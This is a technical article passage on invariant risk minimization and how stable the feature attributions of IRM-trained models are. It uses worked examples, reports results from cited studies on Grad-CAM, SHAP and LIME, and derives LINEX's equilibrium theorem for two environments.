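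The 2026 results from Zhou and colleagues favour IRM somewhat more. The results are accuracies on the group of images with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs. The CelebA task is to predict hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature, and the Waterbirds task is to predict bird type, with the background as the spurious feature. Group DRO, a rival method, trains on the group with the highest error.

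| Dataset | Diversity of environments | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | low | 54% | 61% | – |
| Colored MNIST | high | 76% | 84% | – |
| CelebA | low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | high | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | high | 84% | 86% | 87% |

IRM does better than ERM in every row and worse than group DRO wherever both ran. In the first row, low diversity on Colored MNIST means $\gamma=0$, so the training environments have the same relation between colour and label, and comparing them can't reveal that colour is spurious. IRM still leads ERM by seven points, so some of its advantage must come from something other than comparing environments, perhaps from the penalty discouraging confident fits of any kind. On CelebA and Waterbirds, too, IRM gains most over ERM where diversity is low, though those settings also have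 the strongest spurious bias, which leaves ERM more room to fail. A better score than ERM is therefore weak evidence that IRM has found the core features. The lead can also be small. In a separate Colored MNIST test with 2,000 training images, IRM scored 91% and ERM 90%, a gap of about one standard deviation.

In December 2026, Lopez-Paz conceded that the evidence for IRM's superiority was limited, citing Rosenfeld and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues, and his own 2021 study. One reason he gave is that a class label supplies only a few bits of information per example, so many mechanisms fit the data. The other is that the optimisation is hard enough to require approximations like IRMv1.

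### What each failure does to an explanation

Suppose someone trains a model with IRM, computes faithful attributions for it, and tells users that the highlighted features are core. When IRM fails, the attributions still describe the model correctly, but the label "core" is false. How it is false depends on which assumption failed.

If the label mechanism changes between environments, the scores can be misleading. At the input (1, 1), the rule with weights (0.37, −0.14) gives $X_2$ a score of −0.14. A user would conclude that a higher $X_2$ goes with a lower $Y$, but in both environments it goes with a higher $Y$.

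With too few environments, the explanation is wrong, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. The model that adds snow and fencing together gives both a positive weight, and refitting its classifier at either site doesn't change those weights. The error is even harder to detect in the nonlinear construction. On fresh data from the training hospitals, almost every gradient attribution to a spurious feature is exactly zero, so an auditor who looked only at those hospitals would approve the model. In a distant hospital, the same model starts using those features, and the attributions change with it.

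When the penalty or the optimiser fails, spurious features remain in an explanation that is supposed to be free of them. In the two-bit case, when digit and colour both point to +1, SHAP attributes to colour 26% of the ERM model's output and 35% of the output of the model trained with IRM's single-multiplier version. Anyone who already knew that colour was spurious could at least detect this failure from the attributions.

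Over-invariance makes zero attributions misleading. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, training environments with negative $\theta$ produce a model that gives all the credit to $x_2$, and environments with positive $\theta$ produce one that gives it all to $x_1$. Both models are invariant and both explanations are faithful, but a user who reads a zero as "unrelated to the outcome" is wrong both times. The swap is also a failure of retraining stability, even though IRM did exactly what its definition requires.

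Confusing invariance with causation matters most when people act on an explanation. For example, a patient who learns that stained fingers raised their predicted risk of cancer might scrub them clean, which would lower the model's prediction but not their actual risk.

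## Why an invariant model can still have unstable attributions

Lopez-Paz calls invariance "a property across distributions". *Conformal Inference for Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) states IRM's version as a condition on the expected outcome given the representation. An attribution depends instead on how the model's output changes around one input, and often on a background distribution.

A model can therefore satisfy the constraint exactly while its attributions change between neighbouring inputs, between environments or between training runs.

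### Opposite gradients at neighbouring inputs

Suppose that in every environment the average label depends on one core feature as follows, with noise of variance 1 on top:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]=X_1+0.1\sin(100X_1).$$

Let $f(x_1)$ be the function on the right. It equals the average label at every input, so no classifier placed on top of it can lower the squared error in any environment, which makes it an invariant predictor. The straight line $x_1$ leaves out the ripple, which adds about 0.005 to its squared error. IRMv1 gives the line practically no penalty either, since the ripple is almost uncorrelated with the line when the inputs spread over many waves. IRMv1 therefore favours $f(x_1)$, ripple included, because its error is lower.

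The gradient of $f$ is $1+10\cos(100x_1)$, which falls from 11 at $x_1=0$ to −9 at $x_1=\pi/100$, about 0.03 away. The output rises by only 0.03 between these points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, the change in the explanation divided by the distance between the inputs, is about 640 for this pair and would be zero for a linear model. One loan applicant would be told that a slightly higher value helps a lot, while a nearly identical applicant would be told that it hurts a lot. Both explanations would be correct because the slopes differ at the two points.

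Other explainers behave differently on the same model. With a background symmetric around zero, SHAP gives the feature 0 at the first point and 0.03 at the second. A LIME-like explainer that fits a straight line to $f$ over normally distributed neighbours, with standard deviation $\sigma$, finds the slope

$$1+10\cos(100x_1)\,e^{-5000\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma=0.01$ the explanation still varies between 7.1 and −5.1, but at $\sigma=0.05$ it is 1.00 everywhere. The wider neighbourhood stabilises the explanation by averaging out the local slope, so the explanation no longer shows the effect of a very small change.

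Few real relationships have a ripple like this one, but a trained network can add its own. A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $k$ changes the squared error by about $a^2/2$ and the slope by up to $ak$. With $a=0.01$ and $k=1000$, the error changes by about 0.00005 and the slope by up to 10. Neither term of the IRMv1 objective penalises such a ripple much.

### One patient, two backgrounds

For the simple invariant model $f=x_1$, SHAP with independent features scores $x_1$ as the patient's value minus the background mean. A patient with $x_1=2$ gets a score of +2 in a hospital where the mean is 0 and −1 in a hospital where the mean is 3. The feature raises the prediction in one explanation and lowers it in the other, even though the model and the patient are the same.

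IRM allows this because it lets the distribution of the inputs differ between environments. Both SHAP scores are correct, but each compares the patient with the average at that hospital. The gradient is 1 in both hospitals, so here the gradient is stable and SHAP is not, the reverse of the ripple example.

Attributions can be unstable even when a feature has the same mean in every environment. In Example 1 of the original IRM paper, $X_1$ has mean zero in both environments, but its variance $s$ differs. The average size of its SHAP score under the invariant rule is 0.80 at $s=1$ and 1.60 at $s=4$. So a core feature in an invariant model can double in importance from one environment to the next. An analyst can prevent this by using one background for all environments, but this compares some patients with people from a hospital they never visited.

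Rankings may be more stable than scores under such shifts. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fixed model built from isolation trees on drifting data and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between feature importances in adjacent time windows. So a fixed model can keep much of its ranking without being trained for invariance. The study also warns that a preserved ranking does not guarantee that the features keep their predictive influence or that the top-ranked ones remain faithful to the model's decisions.

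### A steady attribution to a spurious feature

The pooled rule in Example 1 shows that a stable attribution need not mark a core feature. A model that uses only the spurious $X_2$ is the extreme case. Least squares gives $X_2$ the weight $2s/(2s+1)$, which is 0.67 at $s=1$ and 0.89 at $s=4$. Both fitted models have a constant gradient, and all of their attribution goes to $X_2$.

Refitting would expose $X_2$ here only because the two environments differ enough. The weight moves only from 0.990 at $s=50$ to 0.995 at $s=100$. An auditor who refitted the model in those two environments would see almost no change and might conclude that $X_2$ was core, but the model would still fail badly wherever someone altered $X_2$ directly.

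*Feature salience* (2026) notes that attribution methods usually describe a single trained model and were not designed to detect distribution shifts. A user looking for shortcuts has to determine separately whether a feature is a confounder and whether its relation to the label will hold where the model will be used.

### Two formulas with the same predictions

Suppose a hospital stores the same measurement in two columns, so that $x_3$ always equals $x_1$. The models $x_1$ and $5x_1-4x_3$ then give the same output for every patient, so they have the same error and the same IRM penalty in every environment where the copy is exact. IRM therefore cannot distinguish them, but their gradients with respect to $(x_1,x_3)$ are (1, 0) and (5, −4).

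The version of SHAP that breaks correlations also gives the two models different scores. For a patient with the value 2 in both columns, and background means of zero, the scores are (2, 0) for the first model and (10, −8) for the second. The version that conditions on known values gives (1, 1) for both models, since knowing one column reveals the other. These identical scores don't show that if the second column breaks and reads 0, the first model still outputs 2 but the second outputs 10.

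Random starting weights alone can produce different explanations. Because the two columns are identical, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.2) and reaches the invariant predictions ends at (0.75, 0.25), while one that starts at (−0.4, 0.1) ends at (0.25, 0.75). The two resulting models make the same prediction for every patient but give the larger weight to different columns. A small amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would send both runs to (0.5, 0.5), but weight decay is unrelated to invariance.

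The two weights add up to 1 in every version, so an explanation that scored the columns as a group would be stable. Something similar seems to happen with images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that attribution maps can vary with the training seed, but the correlations it computes over image regions were mostly highly stable across seeds for two networks.

### What survives retraining

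Retraining with IRM on a new collection of environments returns the same linear weights if exactly one set of weights gives the best invariant predictor and every collection is varied enough to identify it. The gradient attributions are those weights, so retraining doesn't change them for any input. It doesn't change the SHAP scores either, if the background is fixed. ERM doesn't guarantee this, because its weights depend on the mixture of environments in the pool.

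Example 1 shows the size of the difference. The table gives the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ after training on equal amounts of data from two environments. The weights in the last column minimise the practical objective, IRMv1, at $\lambda=1000$.

| Training environments | ERM | IRM as defined | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.25$ and $0.75$ | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.06 |
| $s=1$ and $4$ | 0.29, 0.71 | 1, 0 | 0.98, 0.10 |
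| $s=9$ and $16$ | 0.07, 0.93 | 1, 0 | 0.91, 0.24 |

For the input (2, 3), SHAP splits the first ERM model's prediction into 1.33 for $X_1$ and 1.00 for $X_2$. After retraining on the last pair of environments, the split is 0.15 and 2.78, so the larger share moves from $X_1$ to $X_2$. IRM as defined gives 2 and 0 every time. IRMv1 comes close, with 1.97 and 0.19 at first and 1.82 and 0.73 at the end.

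The IRMv1 weights drift because, at any finite $\lambda$, a small weight on $X_2$ adds very little penalty. If the weight on $X_1$ is suitably adjusted, a weight of $b$ on $X_2$ lowers the error in proportion to $b$ but raises the penalty only in proportion to $b^4$. The weight left on $X_2$ therefore shrinks only as the cube root of $1/\lambda$, so a thousandfold increase in $\lambda$ cuts it by about a factor of ten.

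In simulations with more features, a larger share of the weight stays on spurious ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) trained several variants of IRM on data with five invariant and ten spurious features. The variant with the usual squared penalty put 59% of the total absolute weight on the invariant features, and one with an absolute-value penalty put 65% on them. An even spread would have put 33% on them, so IRM helped, but more than a third of the weight still went to spurious features.

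Attributions can also be unstable when the predictions don't determine a unique set of weights. With the copied column, infinitely many weightings make the same predictions. Nonlinear models that make the same predictions on the data are sure to have the same gradient at an input only where the data fill the space around it. If the data lie on a thin surface, as they do when one column copies another, the gradient in directions off the surface depends on the initialisation and the optimiser.

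### Smoothness is a separate requirement

Neighbour stability of gradients needs a condition on the shape of the model, and IRM supplies none. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use this one:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)-\nabla_x f(x')\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

The number $\delta$ limits how much the explanation can change inside the ball. If it is zero, the model is linear there. For the rippled predictor at $x_1=0$, even a ball of radius 0.032 requires $\delta=20$. For the model that uses only $X_2$, $\delta$ is zero in a ball of any size. The rippled model is invariant but not smooth, and the $X_2$ model is smooth but not invariant, so neither property implies the other. SHAP with a fixed background requires smoothness in the output rather than the gradient, as in the theorem from Khan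 and colleagues.

Smoothness also fills a gap in the argument about retraining. Two nonlinear models can make nearly identical predictions and have very different slopes. But suppose that both depend on one variable, that their outputs never differ by more than $\eta$, and that neither has a second derivative larger than $L$ in size. By a classical inequality, their slopes then differ by at most $2\sqrt{\eta L}$. The reason is that a large difference in slope can't vanish quickly if both curves bend slowly, so the outputs would drift apart by more than $\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $L=1$, the slopes agree to within 0.2. The rippled predictor has $L=1000$, and the same agreement in output would allow slopes that differ by more than 6. (This form of the inequality assumes that the bounds hold along the whole line, and near the edge of the data it is weaker.)

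For nonlinear models, a useful guarantee of stable gradients after retraining would combine training that returns nearly the same function each time with a limit on curvature. IRM might provide such training under its own assumptions, but the limit on curvature has to come from another source.

### Explanations of models trained with IRM

Few experimenters have examined the attributions of models trained with IRM. The most accessible example is Fast Forward Labs' *Scene*, an interactive comparison of how well IRM and ERM tell coyotes from raccoons in wildlife photographs from the iWildcam dataset. Two cameras supplied the training environments, one with 858 images and the other with 753, and a third camera supplied 522 test images. The two models were about equally accurate on the training cameras, but IRM scored 79% on the new camera and ERM scored 36%.

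Much of the gap could come from how often each model guessed coyote. About 68% of the photographs from each training camera showed coyotes, but 378 of the 522 test photographs showed raccoons. A model that always answered "raccoon" would therefore have scored 72% on the test camera, and one that always answered "coyote" would have scored 28%.

Fast Forward Labs then ran LIME on both models to see which parts of each image they used. In one photograph, the nine most important patches covered the coyote's body for the IRM model but not for the ERM model. However, the site displays all 2,133 images, and its makers report no consistent pattern across them. They say it may be that neither model isolated the animal, that LIME can't show what the models focus on, or both. They didn't measure how stable the explanations were.

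Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) quantified the comparison in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* They used Terra Incognita, about 11,000 camera-trap photographs from four locations, and VLCS, about 25,000 images from four collections. In each test they trained a model on three of the four sources and explained its predictions on the fourth. They generated the explanations with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside an image network to highlight the regions that matter for a class.

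One of their measures tests consistency. It blends an image from a training source with one from the new source, then compares the blended image's attribution map with the same blend of the two original maps. A large gap means the explanation changes irregularly between one image and the other. This is related to neighbour stability, but over much larger steps. The scores are relative to ERM's average. The other measure tests a form of fidelity. It starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in the map's order of importance, and tracks how quickly the model's score for the correct class recovers.

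| Measure on the new source | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita: inconsistency (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Terra Incognita: fidelity (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| VLCS: inconsistency | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| VLCS: fidelity | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

IRM's maps were more consistent than ERM's on all eight held-out sources, but less faithful on seven of them. The consistency gains are only 3% and 8%, and Li and colleagues report averages over three trials without the spread.

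A stability score can also mislead. In their results on Terra Incognita, IRM's fidelity fell by 15% between familiar and new locations, from 0.61 to 0.52, while ERM's fell by 25%, from 0.78 to 0.58. A reader who looked only at the drop would prefer IRM, although its maps were less faithful than ERM's in both familiar and new locations.

Li and colleagues also trained models directly for consistent explanations, with a second penalty to keep the maps sparse. On one VLCS source, using the sparsity penalty alone reduced inconsistency from 1.00 to 0.36, but it also reduced fidelity from 0.76 to 0.70 and accuracy from 75% to 71%. The full method improved on ERM on all three measures. The size of the improvement in consistency is unclear, because the paper gives the method's inconsistency on that source as 0.23 in one place and 0.77 in another.

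These results may not hold for explainers other than Grad-CAM. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three chest X-ray networks at two stages of training, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. They measured how much the regions highlighted at the two stages overlapped. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, at 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, at 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 came last both times. They did not test IRM, but their result means that a claim like "IRM makes explanations more stable" is incomplete unless it names the explainer.

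Neither Fast Forward Labs nor Li and colleagues compared explanations of the same input before and after retraining, which is where IRM has the best theoretical case. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared attribution stability under IRM and ERM. The closest recent work, *SIFT* (2026), concerns representations. It uses IRM and an adversarial method that hides the environment from the classifier to train detectors that check whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. *SIFT* proposes that this training makes representations vary less between random seeds, because environment-specific features are the most sensitive to initialisation and data order. If so, attributions might become steadier too. But the study also found that averaging detectors from several seeds could achieve a substantial fraction of the advantage without invariance training.

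Some evidence, however, suggests that IRMv1 may not produce the invariant representation that the retraining argument needs. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) plotted the internal features of networks trained on rotated digits. IRMv1's features were arranged differently on familiar and unfamiliar rotations, while those of a variant with an added information bottleneck looked more alike. This was a visual check on a toy network, so it supports only a modest doubt.

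### Attribution maps from other kinds of invariance training

A larger literature uses attribution maps to argue that a training method has made a model rely on the right features. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested that argument in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using methods other than IRM. Their methods rely on masks, in which an expert marks the region of an image that matters. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to an image and to the same image with its background shuffled. An adversarial method has the same goal but trains a second network to tell the two responses apart. GradMask and "right for the right reasons" penalise gradients outside the mask, and a control model trains on the shuffled images alone.

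On synthetic images with a planted shortcut, better generalisation went together with better attribution maps. The results differed on two X-ray tasks. In the first, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick training patients came from one of two hospital datasets. In the second, detecting pneumonia, 90% of the sick training patients had X-rays taken from one particular view. The test sets reversed these correlations. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the expert's mask and the most important pixels according to integrated gradients. This attribution method averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the input image. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

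| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to 0.68, the best of the six, but its overlap with the expert's region was the worst. GradMask improved the overlap but still performed at chance. Viviano and colleagues conclude that a model can generalise well without good maps, or have good maps and generalise poorly. They acknowledge that their samples were small and the shifts severe. They also note that a network may build a filter from features inside the mask and then respond to similar features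 outside it, so a penalty on location doesn't fully control what the model uses. They measured agreement with an expert rather than stability, but the result weakens the expectation that training for invariance will visibly improve explanations.

Papers on new generalisation methods rarely test attributions this carefully. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) shows attribution maps that highlight dogs and the water around them for an ordinary network, but mostly the dogs for the paper's own network. *Multiscale and Multilayer Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2023) illustrates "through examples" that its model seems to focus on invariant properties.

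*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) calls its maps "cherry-picked". They show group DRO moving a model's focus from rulers in the photograph to the lesion, though the paper includes a case of the opposite and says such cases were considerably less frequent. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) selected its ten bird images at random, which is better practice. In some of those images, the models trained with ordinary training and group DRO already ignored the background. None of these four papers offers its maps as a test of IRM, and a few images don't measure stability, even if they are selected at random.

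*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) builds Grad-CAM into training. It trains one classifier for the label and another for a known confounder, such as the background, and penalises overlap between their Grad-CAM maps. On a hard benchmark of dog breeds and backgrounds, eX2L reached 66% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 55% for ERM and 35% for IRM.

In a preliminary test on coloured digits, however, the map penalty could not replace balanced sampling. The same version of the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 5% with ordinary sampling and 66% when every combination of label and colour appeared equally often. Medina and colleagues compare IRM only on accuracy, and they show their attribution maps as figures without scoring them.

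### Training for steadier attributions

Researchers who wanted stable explanations have mostly worked on smoothness directly. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied what happens when a lender updates its model after telling a refused applicant what to change. Their theory has two steps. It first bounds how far the parameters $\theta$ move when the training data change from $D_1$ to $D_2$, up to a small constant:

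$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{L_x\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the datasets, $L_x$ bounds how fast the first model responds to changes in its input, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay. The average change in the gradients is at most a constant times the change in the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, that constant grows with the curvature of the activation function. The argument assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that training finds a unique minimum. The copied column destroys this kind of uniqueness.

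The experiments agree with the theory. Meyer and colleagues trained a network on World Health Organization life expectancy data from before 2012, then retrained it from scratch on all years, starting from the same initial weights. The gradients changed by an average of 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a weight decay of 0.001, and 0.003 with a weight decay of 0.01. Part of that last drop may be only because strong weight decay shrinks all gradients. But on loan applicant data, more weight decay also improved agreement on the top five features and their signs, which does not depend on the gradients' scale. Replacing the sharp-cornered ReLU activation with a smooth one reduced the average change from 0.150 to 0.076.

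The choice of explainer mattered at least as much. The table shows how often the three most important features and their signs stayed the same after retraining. The life-expectancy column uses the added years, and for the other two datasets the experimenters added noise to the training data.

| Explainer | Life expectancy | Loan applicants | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 18% | 7% | 62% |
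| SmoothGrad | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| LIME | 27% | 18% | 86% |
| SHAP | 13% | 19% | 65% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random neighbours of the input, much as the wide neighbourhood averaged over the ripple. Some of its advantage may therefore come from discarding local detail, and these scores measure agreement but not fidelity. The figures for the income data are high partly because it has only six features. The experiments show that ordinary training choices can greatly improve retraining stability. None of the networks used IRM, so the experiments don't show whether it would add anything.

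Ghitu and colleagues put smoothness into the training objective. Like "right for the right reasons", their method takes masks that mark irrelevant features and penalises the gradients there. But a gradient can be small at the training input and large right next to it, so they penalise the largest masked gradient in a ball around the input:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

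The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so the method approximates it by random sampling, adversarial search, or computing a guaranteed upper bound.

The version with the upper bound did best on most datasets. On digits with a planted shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 22% with ERM, 85% with the older penalty and 95% with the upper-bound version. A certified limit on how much the masked gradients can vary fell from about 500 with ERM to 0.9. On real photographs of skin lesions, the older penalty had by far the lowest limit (0.002, against 0.4 for ERM and 0.9 for the upper-bound version), but its worst-group accuracy was 63%, compared with 72% for the upper-bound version. Ghitu and colleagues explain that the older penalty had made the model insensitive to both core and irrelevant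 features.

They compared their method with ERM and other mask-based methods, but not with IRM. Their method requires someone to mark the irrelevant features in advance, whereas IRM tries to infer them from the environments. By design, it does not penalise the gradients of the core features, so if $x_1$ is marked as relevant, the rippled predictor incurs no penalty even though its gradient varies from 11 to −9.

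## How LINEX builds invariance into a local explainer

LINEX (locally invariant explanations), the method from Dhurandhar and colleagues, aims to make explanations steadier by changing the explainer rather than training a smoother or more invariant model. LIME fits one linear model to the whole neighbourhood of an input. LINEX instead treats several versions of that neighbourhood as environments and limits a coefficient when its estimates differ between them.

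LINEX is meant to give advice that people can act on. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to tell one loan applicant to increase their salary and a nearly identical applicant to decrease theirs. They want an attribution to keep the same sign among neighbours and to be conservative in size.

### Taking turns at the residual

LINEX begins by building $k$ local environments around the input $x$. Each is a set of perturbed inputs together with the model's outputs on them. Every environment $i$ has its own vector of coefficients $w_i$, which starts at zero. The environments then take turns. When it is the turn of environment $i$, LINEX adds up the vectors of all the others, subtracts the resulting prediction from the model's output, and fits $w_i$ to what remains:

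$$w_i=\arg\min_{u}\sum_{\tilde x\in\xi_i(x)}\Big(f(\tilde x)-\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\Big)^{\!\top}\tilde x-u^\top\tilde x\Big)^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\Big\|\sum_{j\ne i}w_j+u\Big\|_1\le t\ \text{ and }\ \|u\|_\infty\le\gamma.$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model and $\xi_i(x)$ is the set of perturbed inputs in environment $i$. The turns continue until no vector changes by more than a small threshold in a full round. The explanation is the sum of the $w_i$. A single $w_i$ cannot be interpreted by itself, and two of them can be large with opposite signs while their sum is small.

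The $\ell_1$ bound $t$ limits the sum of the absolute coefficients in the whole explanation. As in LIME, this is meant to keep the explanation short, because a tight limit pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The $\ell_\infty$ bound $\gamma$ limits every entry of each environment's own vector and produces the behaviour that distinguishes LINEX from LIME.

An example from the paper's supplement shows why the method needs $\gamma$. The function to explain has two inputs, $x$ and $y$. It rises gently with $y$. Along $x$ it is flat at first, then climbs abruptly, then falls gradually. The point to explain is $(1, 0)$, near the top of the climb. Dhurandhar and colleagues sample two environments around it from normal distributions, a narrow one with variance 0.5 and a wide one with variance 2. Separate linear fits give $(x, y)$ coefficients of (−0.033, 0.098) in the narrow environment and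 (0.084, 0.102) in the wide one. The $y$ coefficient is nearly the same in both, but the $x$ coefficient changes sign.

The table follows the coefficient of $x$ turn by turn, with $\gamma=0.3$ for illustration and the two inputs treated as uncorrelated:

| Turn | Environment that moves | Narrow | Wide | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | narrow | −0.033 | 0 | −0.033 |
| 2 | wide | −0.033 | 0.117 | 0.084 |
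| 3 | narrow | −0.150 | 0.117 | −0.033 |
| 4 | wide | −0.150 | 0.234 | 0.084 |
| 5 | narrow | −0.267 | 0.234 | −0.033 |
| 6 | wide | −0.267 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| 7 | narrow | −0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

Each turn moves the sum back to the value that best fits the environment taking that turn. Without $\gamma$, the sum would alternate forever between −0.033 and 0.084, and the two coefficients would grow by 0.117 a turn. $\gamma$ stops this by limiting both coefficients, which reach their limits and cancel each other out.

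Three years before the LINEX paper appeared at NeurIPS, *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) analysed the same bounded game with true labels in place of a model's outputs. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no environment can lower its own error by changing only its own vector. The paper proves that the unbounded game with two environments has an equilibrium only if the separate fits are identical, and that the bounded game always has one. It also gives a limit of $2\gamma/\Delta$ on the number of turns, where $\Delta$ is the smallest non-zero gap between the two environments' coefficients for any feature. In the example, the coefficients of $y$ are only 0.004 apart, so with $\gamma=0.3$ the limit is 150 turns.

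### The theorem for two environments

Suppose that separate least-squares fits in the two environments give a feature the coefficients $a$ and $b$. Theorem 1 of the LINEX paper then determines the feature's coefficient $v$ in the explanation:

$$v=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sgn}(a)\,\min(|a|,|b|) & \text{if } ab>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(a)$ is the sign of $a$. In words, a feature whose two coefficients have opposite signs gets zero. A feature whose coefficients have the same sign gets the smaller of the two in size.

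The theorem assumes that the features are independent within each local environment, which holds if the perturbations are independent Gaussian noise. It also assumes $t\ge\gamma d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so that the $\ell_1$ bound never binds. Ahuja and colleagues state that the proof also requires every feature to have mean zero, which one can arrange by measuring features as distances from $x$ and allowing an intercept. They also state that $\gamma$ must be at least as large as every coefficient in the separate fits. In their experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues meet this condition by setting $\gamma$ to the largest coefficient that LIME finds in either environment.

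The proof can treat one feature at a time, because the features are independent and have mean zero, so the squared error splits into a separate term for each. As $v$ varies, the error in environment 1 is a constant plus a multiple of $(v-a)^2$, and in environment 2 it is a constant plus a multiple of $(v-b)^2$.

If $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, with $a<0<b$, then the equilibrium has $v=0$. If $v$ were positive, it would be above $a$, so environment 1 could lower its error by lowering its own coefficient. At an equilibrium it can't, so its coefficient must already be at $-\gamma$. But the other coefficient is at most $\gamma$, so $v\le 0$, a contradiction. The symmetric argument rules out $v<0$.

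Now suppose $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, starting with $0<a\le b$. If $v$ were below $a$, both errors would fall as $v$ rose, so both environments' coefficients would be at $+\gamma$ and $v$ would equal $2\gamma$, which is more than $a$. If $v$ were above $a$, environment 1's coefficient would be at $-\gamma$, which would make $v\le 0$. Both cases are contradictory, so $v=a$. If $a$ and $b$ are both negative, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

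The equal-signs case requires only $2\gamma\ge a$, so $\gamma$ can be as low as half the smaller coefficient. The opposite-signs case works for any positive $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ does not need precise tuning. For one flower in the Iris dataset, Dhurandhar and colleagues started from $\gamma=0.329$ and found the same explanation at all larger values and at smaller values down to 0.165. Below that, the coefficients shrank smoothly.

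Under the theorem's assumptions, LINEX returns the median of $a$, $b$ and 0. A median changes by no more than the largest change among its inputs, so a LINEX coefficient never changes by more than the less steady of the two fits, though this guarantee is only as good as the fits themselves.

### What the example gives

For the function with the abrupt climb, the theorem predicts (0, 0.098):

| Method | Coefficient of $x$ | Coefficient of $y$ |
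|---|---|---|
| Narrow environment alone | −0.033 | 0.098 |
| Wide environment alone | 0.084 | 0.102 |
| One fit to both environments pooled | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| LINEX, as the theorem predicts | 0 | 0.098 |
| LINEX, as reported | 0.0 | 0.093 |

The reported 0.093 is slightly too low, and the pooled fit suggests that this is because the inputs are only roughly centred and uncorrelated in these finite samples. If they were exactly centred and uncorrelated in both samples, the pooled coefficient of $y$ would be a weighted average of 0.098 and 0.102, but it is 0.095, below both. With a small chance correlation of 0.15 between $x$ and $y$ in the narrow sample, forcing the coefficient of $x$ from −0.033 to 0 would lower the best coefficient of $y$ by 0.005, to the reported 0.093.

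A coefficient of 0 for $x$ is sensible as advice, since nobody should tell a user to raise $x$ when the effect reverses a short distance away, but it is misleading as a description of the model. A function that ignored $x$ altogether would also get a 0, and LINEX gives the user no way to tell the two cases apart. The 0 also lowers fidelity somewhat. By the error formula in the proof, it adds 0.0147 to the total squared error of the two separate fits, compared with 0.0080 for the pooled coefficient of 0.029.

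*ExSum* raised this case with its decision tree, where a correct explanation has to change abruptly. LINEX returns a stable coefficient near the climb without indicating that no coefficient there is both stable and faithful.

### More than two environments

With more than two environments, the rule depends on whether their number is odd or even. At the equilibrium, environments whose own fit lies above the sum have a coefficient of $+\gamma$, and those whose fit lies below it have $-\gamma$. With an odd number of environments, these coefficients cancel in pairs and leave only the middle environment's, so LINEX returns the median of the fits. With an even number, the middle two follow the two-environment rule, which is equivalent to adding a 0 to the list of fits and taking the median.

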